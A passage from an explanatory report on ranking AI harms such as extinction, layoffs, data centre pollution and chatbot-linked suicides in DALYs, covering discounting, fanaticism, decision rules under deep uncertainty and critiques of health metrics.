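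| Everyone in the next 1,000 years | 8,200 | 820 | 273 |
| Everyone in the next million years | 8.2 million | 820 | 273 |

Counting a million years of future people as well as those alive today multiplies the loss by 20,000 without discounting, but raises it by less than a third at a 3% discount rate. The choice of discount rate can therefore determine how much future generations affect the estimate, even if no one has discussed whether they should count.

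Opponents of discounting object that at 3%, one death today counts as much as about 8,000 deaths in 300 years. They accept discounting for money, because people who expect to be richer later will value an extra dollar less, but they argue that a year of health will do a person as much good in 2326 as it does now. Defenders reply that without discounting, the present generation would be obliged to give up nearly everything that could help the countless people of the future. A less disputed reason to discount is that those people may never exist. If other threats carry a 0.1% annual chance of ending humanity, it can expect to last only about another 1,000 years. Anyone who claims both that extinction is likely now and that a vast future is at stake has to believe that the danger will later fall almost to zero, a contested idea known as the "time of perils" hypothesis.

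Some philosophers deny that extinction harms people who are never born, because nobody exists to suffer the loss. DALYs fit that view because they count only losses to people who have lived. In his best-known objection, Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. But if we count DALYs only for people alive now, the smaller war causes a loss of 406 billion and the larger one 410 billion, so extinction adds only 1%.

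The dispute over counting future people matters much less when the probability of catastrophe is substantial than when it is minute. In Jones's model, where the probability is substantial, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP if we include as many future people as are alive today and value each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining life. Either figure would justify a large programme.

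### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Suppose a funder can either save 1,000 people for certain, each with 50 years left, or lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 billion. If the funder counts everyone in the next million years without discounting, the second option has an expected value of 82,000 healthy years, against 50,000 for the first. A funder who maximises expected value would therefore let the 1,000 people die for a change that will almost certainly make no difference. If the assumed future were larger, an even smaller probability would lead to the same choice. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of vast outcomes decide in this way.

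One remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, but then whether a risk counts depends on how finely the risks are divided. A regulator who ignored anything below one in a million would dismiss each of 1,000 independent pathways with a one in 2 million chance of disaster, although together they carry a risk of about one in 2,000.

Defenders of expected value also have an argument from small steps. Most people would accept a 1% smaller chance of success in return for saving ten times as many lives. After 2,000 such trades, they would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of lives. To avoid that result, they must refuse one of the trades, however large the gain, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory faces a version of this choice. A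 critic can answer that refusing one trade is still less absurd than accepting the last one.

It isn't clear that the AI case is fanatical. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is not tiny, and governments spend money on much less likely disasters. The charge is stronger against individual projects. At 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion, a $1 million grant changes the risk by 1.5 in 10 million. One vote in a national election has a similarly small chance of changing the result, and few people call voting fanatical, but voters have a much better idea than funders do of which way they are pushing the outcome.

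### Curves, percentiles and weights

Analysts can show a tail risk as an exceedance curve instead of reducing it to its mean. For each size of loss, the curve gives the probability of a loss at least that large, so readers can see both the frequent small losses and the rare large ones. Willis and colleagues' figures for asteroids give three points on such a curve. Objects about 30 metres across can devastate a city and strike roughly every 100 years. Those of 300 metres can devastate a country and strike every 100,000 years, and those of 3,000 metres can devastate the world and strike every 10 million years.

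For AI, the 2026 survey gives two rough points on the tail. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the pace of progress, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The death threshold rises about 16-million-fold between those points, while the probability falls only 12- to 62-fold. Under an uncapped Pareto law with an exponent of 0.5, the probability would fall about 4,000-fold. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a heavier tail than the one in the example. However, the lower point is unreliable because its two thresholds differ by a factor of 200 if 50 deaths are valued at $500 million, or $10 million per life.

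Fixed percentiles are more stable than means. In the Pareto example, lowering the cap from 8 billion to 80 million cut the mean tenfold but the 95th percentile by only 11%. But a percentile can miss a disaster entirely. If extinction has a one in 10,000 chance this year and the pathway otherwise does no harm, its burden is zero at the 99.9th percentile and 410 billion DALYs at the 99.995th. Averaging the worst 1% of outcomes avoids that jump and gives 4.1 billion DALYs, but this figure, like the mean, is proportional to the probability of extinction.

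Risk-averse weights keep a single total but give bad outcomes more influence than their probabilities alone would. In a simple version, an analyst replaces the probability of the disaster with its square root. A 7 in 10 million chance of extinction then gets a weight of about 8 in 10,000, and its weighted burden is about 1,200 times that of the million layoffs, though the two were equal before weighting. Someone who wants the public to be safe from the worst outcomes might accept that, but there is no evidence in the data for choosing the square root over a milder adjustment.

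Funders may also be averse to spending money that achieves nothing or does harm. Rethink Priorities tested this aversion on two hypothetical projects with similar mean benefits, 188 and 200 DALYs averted per $1,000. If the first project has any effect, it has a 90% chance of lowering existential risk rather than raising it. For the second, that chance is 55%. A funder even slightly averse to making things worse would rank the second project below doing nothing, but could still find the first worthwhile. Aversion to wasted or harmful spending can therefore move work against extinction down a ranking of grants, even though aversion to the worst outcomes moves extinction up a ranking of harms.

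## Rank the pathways under deep uncertainty and report the result

Exceedance curves, percentiles and risk-averse weights all require probabilities, and experts have not agreed on any for an AI catastrophe. An analyst can still rank the harm pathways by varying the probabilities and checking which pathways change position.

### What a 95% interval leaves out

The GBD's interval for diabetes, 75.2 to 107 million DALYs, expresses statistical uncertainty. The analysts agree on what diabetes is, which model to use and what they are counting, and better data would usually narrow the interval. Under deep uncertainty, as *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* explains, people may lack knowledge or agreement about what belongs to the system they are studying, which results matter and by how much, and how likely the uncertain inputs are. Extinction caused by AI meets all three conditions,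 because experts disagree about how it would happen, whether people not yet born should count, and how probable it is.

More data would not necessarily settle such disputes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what econometricians call identification problems, which do not shrink as the sample grows. If only 2% of voters answer a poll, a larger poll with the same response rate would still leave the views of the other 98% unknown. Similarly, nobody can observe how a chatbot user would have fared without the chatbot, however many users a study follows. Researchers can get an exact answer by making a strong assumption, but Manski calls the result "incredible certitude" if there is no good reason to believe the assumption. A ranking based on one exact probability of extinction would be an example.

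*Dark Speculation* uses the term "radical uncertainty" for the inability to list every possible AI disaster. In Knightian uncertainty, people can list the events but can't say how likely each one is. The paper proposes that a team write disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the losses and probability of each. American insurers already estimate losses from terrorism scenarios. In 2024, the government asked them in a questionnaire to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Those losses are much easier to estimate than the chance that someone will set off such a bomb.

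### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists have developed several rules for such situations. In this invented example, a regulator is considering AI models that design proteins, which could help people make either medicines or weapons. Losses are measured in healthy years and include those lost when regulation delays medicines. The last two columns are for a 1% and a 30% chance that the models are dangerous.

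| Policy | Loss if models are safe | Loss if models are dangerous | Largest regret | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Screen users | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 16,000 |
| Ban | 28,000 | 25,000 | 28,000 | 27,970 | 27,100 |

The regulator should first discard any policy that is dominated, meaning that another policy is at least as good in every case and better in some. For example, the ban in the table would dominate a badly run ban that led to the loss of 30,000 healthy years if the models were safe and 26,000 if they were dangerous. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus on this step, but there is no single best way to choose among the remaining policies.

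A cautious regulator might use maximin, which picks the policy with the least bad worst case. That is the ban, since it never costs more than 28,000. Minimax regret instead compares each policy with the best one available in the same circumstances:

regret = loss under this policy − loss under the best policy for that case

If the models are safe, the ban has a regret of 28,000 healthy years, because having no rule would have lost none. If they are dangerous, screening has a regret of 5,000, because a ban would have lost 5,000 fewer. Minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is screening, at 10,000. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two give the same answer only in special cases. Maximin rejects screening because its worst case is 2,000 healthy years worse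 than the ban's, and doesn't count the 18,000 that screening would save over a ban if the models were safe.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the same method on a larger scale to compare emissions policies across many model structures. Each policy gets 100 regret values, and the paper selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also tests selecting the policy with the smallest average regret, but an average depends on how many futures of each kind the analysts include.

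If experts agree that the chance of danger lies between 1% and 30%, the regulator can use the whole range. Such a range is an example of a credal set, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines as a closed, convex set of probability measures. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members also belongs to the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) names three rules for choosing with such sets:

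- Γ-maximin picks the policy with the smallest expected loss at its least favourable probability. That is screening, at 16,000.
- Maximality drops a policy if one rival does better at every probability in the set. Screening always beats the ban, so the ban goes.
- E-admissibility keeps a policy only if it is best at some probability in the set. Having no rule is best below 12.5% and screening is best above it, so both stay.

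E-admissibility can be stricter than maximality, because a policy may not be best under any of the probabilities considered even though no single rival beats it under all of them. In the example, under both rules, the regulator only needs to determine whether the chance of danger is above or below 12.5%. But all three rules average over outcomes, so they can allow a severe risk whose probability is well known and low.

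Robust decision making (RDM) deals with many uncertain facts at once. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to test strategies against many plausible futures rather than to make better predictions. In the protein example, the analysts and the regulator would first agree on the policies, the losses that matter and the facts in doubt, such as how well screening stops misuse and how long a ban delays new drugs. A computer would then calculate each policy's loss under thousands of combinations of those facts, and the analysts would look for what a policy's failures have in common. Screening might fail mainly when criminals can run a copied model on their own computers. The analysts would then add a rule against copying and run the tests again. The regulator would need to judge only how plausible the remaining conditions for failure are.

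### Uses in AI policy

Several researchers proposed such methods for AI in 2026. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments plan too narrowly when they prepare for whichever risk has the highest expected harm. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms, such as the one that causes COVID-19.

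Their alternative starts with scenarios for four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. They chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, then rated what a government could do in each. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and compared five decision rules. One rule favoured actions that help in many futures without serious side effects, and another, actions with no substitute in the worst cases.

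Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions could stop it in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed AI system could in 32%. The pilot is too small to establish this pattern, but if a full study found it too, governments could start building some capabilities before they agreed on the probability of a catastrophe.

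Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, but they concede that this isn't neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines how much each type of threat counts. Twelve of 15 older US national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

Other proposals focus on what people would do in a crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a public registry in which AI companies and government agencies file their planned responses to shared scenarios. People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still say what they would do in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios and set triggers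 for new plans. One possible trigger is AI substantially automating over half of AI research. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* argues for preserving options because governments would need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI.

All these proposals compare responses, and none ranks harms in DALYs. That is reasonable, because a government has to decide what to do. But an analyst who wants to rank harms by regret has to add assumptions about what can be done about each one.

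### Four pathways in one table

The next table collects earlier estimates, which are all illustrative. The evidence grades follow a scheme invented for this example. A pathway gets an A if researchers have measured both how many people AI exposes and how the exposure affects health, and a B if they have modelled both from data. It gets a C if only one is based on data, and a D if neither is.

| Pathway | DALYs | Range | Grade | Assumption that matters most |
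|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data centre pollution in 2028 | about 20,000 | 13,200–26,200 | B | AI's share of data centre electricity |
| One million layoffs caused by AI | 270,000 | 16,000–520,000 | C | That AI causes a million layoffs |
| 1% change in suicides among chatbot users, over one year | 48,600 lost or saved | −48,600 to 48,600 | C | Whether chatbots raise or lower suicides |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 410 billion | 41,000 to 41 billion in expectation | D | The annual probability |

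The ranges are not comparable. The pollution range reflects only different assumptions about years lost per death, and it includes all data centre pollution, not just AI's share. Counting only that share could bring the figure as low as about 2,000. The layoff range is statistical, and the chatbot range reflects only that nobody knows the direction of the effect. The extinction range comes from annual probabilities of one in ten million to one in ten. The estimates also use different life tables, and using the GBD's would nearly double the layoff estimate, to about 505,000.

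By severity, the order is extinction, layoffs, suicides and pollution, whatever the chance of extinction.

The ranking by expected burden does depend on probabilities. Suppose the pollution and the layoffs are certain, and chatbots are equally likely to raise or lower suicides by 1%. The expected burden of the suicides is then zero.

| Annual chance of extinction | Expected DALYs from extinction | Order by expected burden |
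|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 41,000 | Layoffs, extinction, pollution, suicides |
| 1 in 1 million | 410,000 | Extinction, layoffs, pollution, suicides |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 million | Extinction, layoffs, pollution, suicides |
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 billion | Extinction, layoffs, pollution, suicides |
| 1 in 10 | 41 billion | Extinction, layoffs, pollution, suicides |

As the probability of extinction rises a millionfold, only one pair of pathways changes places, with extinction overtaking layoffs at about one in 1.5 million. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in ten therefore agree on the whole order. They would still disagree enormously about how much to spend, because their estimates of the expected burden differ by a factor of 100,000. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100 million would have a different order, with extinction below pollution.

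The maximality rule doesn't require an analyst to choose one probability. An analyst who accepts the whole range of probabilities from one in ten million to one in ten can use it to rank both extinction and layoffs above pollution, but can't rank extinction against layoffs.

A fixed probability cut-off can hide this part of the ranking. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks with an estimated probability below one in 100,000 a year. An extinction risk at that cut-off would have an expected burden of 4.1 million DALYs a year, 15 times that of the million layoffs. The cut-off makes sense for floods, whose damage has a limit, but not for events that could kill everyone.

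The other positions depend on different assumptions. Pollution moves above layoffs if AI causes fewer than about 74,000 layoffs, or if the true loss per layoff is near the low end of its range. Suicides move above pollution if the chance that chatbots raise suicides rather than lower them is more than about 70%. A better study of chatbots or a better count of layoffs could therefore change the lower half of the list, whatever anyone believes about extinction.

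### Ranking by regret

To rank by regret, suppose a regulator can fund one of four programmes that cost the same, and each would remove 1% of its pathway's burden. The chatbot programme would remove 1% of chatbots' net effect on suicides, so it would do harm if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause. The table shows the DALYs each programme would avert if the annual chance of extinction is at the low or high end of its range.

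| Programme against | Averted at 1 in 10 million | Averted at 1 in 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 410 | 410 million | 2,290 |
| Layoffs | 2,700 | 2,700 | 409,997,300 |
| Pollution | 200 | 200 | 409,999,800 |
| Suicides | −486 to 486 | −486 to 486 | 410,000,486 |

Funding the extinction programme could at worst avert 2,290 fewer DALYs than funding work on layoffs, whereas funding anything else could forgo about 410 million. Extinction therefore ranks first under minimax regret, as it does whenever the highest probability in the range is above about one in 820,000. The rule gives no extra weight to the middle of the range, so a single expert who insists on including a probability of one in ten can determine the result.

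The order also depends on work against extinction not increasing the risk. If it could raise the risk by 1%, its largest regret would be 410,002,700 and it would fall from first place to last. But the largest regrets of the four programmes would then differ by only a few thousand in 410 million, far too little to justify choosing one programme over another. The regret ranking is therefore less stable than the ranking by expected burden, and an analyst should publish it only with the assumptions about what each programme achieves.

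### Reporting the ranking

Health researchers already have a standard for publishing such estimates, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), which a group convened by the WHO published in 2016. Its 18 items require researchers to list and share their data, describe every step of the analysis, say how others can get the code, and state which sources of uncertainty they included and which they left out. Under that last requirement, an analyst would have to say, for example, that the pollution range leaves out uncertainty about AI's share of the electricity.

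Every figure in a ranking should have its range and evidence grade beside it, because readers may copy a single row into a speech or a budget request. The grade also needs an explanation because, as Willis and colleagues point out, low confidence in an estimate is different from low probability. For example, a D for extinction reflects poor evidence and doesn't mean extinction is unlikely.

Analysts should also publish each pathway's range of possible ranks. Across the probabilities and central estimates used here, extinction and layoffs each rank first or second by expected burden. Reporting "first or second" is less striking than "1", but it keeps readers from mistaking the analyst's choice of probability for a finding.

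Another column should show who bears the loss. For data centre pollution, it would list the counties with the most deaths and their residents' income and race. For layoffs, it would separate people by age and by whether they have health insurance.

The analyst should list value judgements separately and recalculate the ranking for each alternative. At a one in ten million annual chance of extinction, layoffs rank first if only people alive today count. If everyone in the next 1,000 years counts equally, the expected loss from extinction rises from 41,000 to 820,000 healthy years, and extinction ranks first. Both rankings use the same facts, but readers can't see that unless the analyst states which people were counted.

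Open code lets sceptics enter their own probabilities and see how the ranking changes. Sharing data will be harder for AI, because much of the data consists of private conversations or commercial records. Companies could still publish counts of users by age and country, and let independent researchers analyse the sensitive records securely. If a company refuses, the report should list the missing data.

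### A large burden is not a priority

In 1999 the British health economist Alan Williams attacked the use of the GBD to set priorities. He argued that planners need to know how much health additional spending would buy, which they can't learn from a disease's total burden. A disease may cause enormous suffering that nobody knows how to prevent, while a cheap treatment exists for a much rarer one. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the GBD, replied that planners need both burden and cost-effectiveness estimates.

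Suppose the missing catalytic equipment for the Colossus 2 turbines costs $3 million a year and averts 100 DALYs, or $30,000 per DALY, while a programme for laid-off workers costs $100 million and averts 1,000 DALYs, or $100,000 per DALY. Both costs and the worker programme's effect are invented. A regulator with $3 million should buy the equipment, even though the million layoffs cause more than 1,500 times as much health loss as the turbines.

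Burden still limits what any programme can achieve, so nothing done about the turbines can avert more than 170 DALYs a year, the top of their range. A funder deciding where to look for new remedies, before anyone knows what works, has good reason to start with the large burdens. Murray and Lopez were right that such decisions need both kinds of estimate, but Williams's point matters more for a regulator choosing between existing programmes. An AI ranking should have a column for the cost per DALY averted, left blank where nobody has tested a remedy.

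### How metrics distort policy

Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* that once a metric is established, governments and donors focus on improving the number, and harms that are hard to count lose funding. In Mozambique, a rapid expansion of HIV programmes, which donors justified partly with DALY-based evidence, drew health workers away from primary care. This harmed mothers and children, whom the programmes' indicators did not cover.

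Critics also object to who produces the numbers. The Gates Foundation, which uses DALY-based evidence to choose its grants, gave the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation $105 million in 2007 and another $279 million in 2017. An AI company that paid for a ranking of AI harms would have a stronger conflict of interest, because the ranking could affect how governments regulate its products.

The same paper acknowledges that DALYs drew attention to mental illness, which death counts had long neglected, although Abdi and colleagues say that DALYs still don't capture it well. Dropping the measure could therefore make some harms less visible. The paper calls for more investment in countries' own records, a say for affected communities in setting disability weights, and qualitative evidence alongside the numbers. For AI, such evidence could include testimony from people whom an algorithm wrongly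 refused benefits, a harm that a DALY table may count as zero.

Thin data are another problem because the GBD fills the gaps with models. Bhutta reports that earlier rounds may have overestimated deaths among Africans over 50, and that some recent changes in death rates look implausible in countries without annual surveys. The United States has also stopped supporting the demographic and health surveys that many countries relied on. Abdi and colleagues note that the WHO's and the institute's estimates of child deaths have differed by 15% to 20% in several regions. That is a serious disagreement for such a basic measure, though it is small compared with the 33-fold range for layoffs.

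Bhutta nevertheless considers the GBD a major public good, and argues for better records rather than fewer estimates. The Kyrgyz Republic built a complete national birth registry when its income per person was around $1,200 a year, so rich countries could afford to record which AI systems their hospitals, employers and benefit offices use. Those records would improve an AI ranking more than another model of missing data would.

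### When separate lists are better

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that analyses based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem in their assessment of catastrophic risks for the US government. They described every risk in the same format, with separate entries for deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capability, and a note on the quality of the evidence. They did not rank the risks by probability times consequence, because the risks arise from such different processes, and the evidence about them differs so much, that a single number "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

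A single ranking works best when one organisation divides one budget, the evidence is of similar quality, and the unit captures most of the harm. A state air regulator could rank data centres, diesel trucks and wood stoves by DALYs without much difficulty. If a national government added election fraud and extinction to that list, the ranking would depend mostly on the government's assumptions.

The government could instead keep separate lists of continuing harms, catastrophes and harms to rights. It would measure continuing harms in DALYs and use the list of catastrophes to decide what to prepare for. It could then assess each list with methods that suit the evidence, and a new forecast of extinction would not lower the priority of pollution control.

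Separate lists only postpone the trade-off, because a finance ministry still has to divide money between them. Suppose the layoff programme and the extinction programme cost the same, and each removes 1% of its pathway's burden. If the ministry considers them equally good value, it is implicitly treating the annual chance of extinction as about one in 1.5 million.
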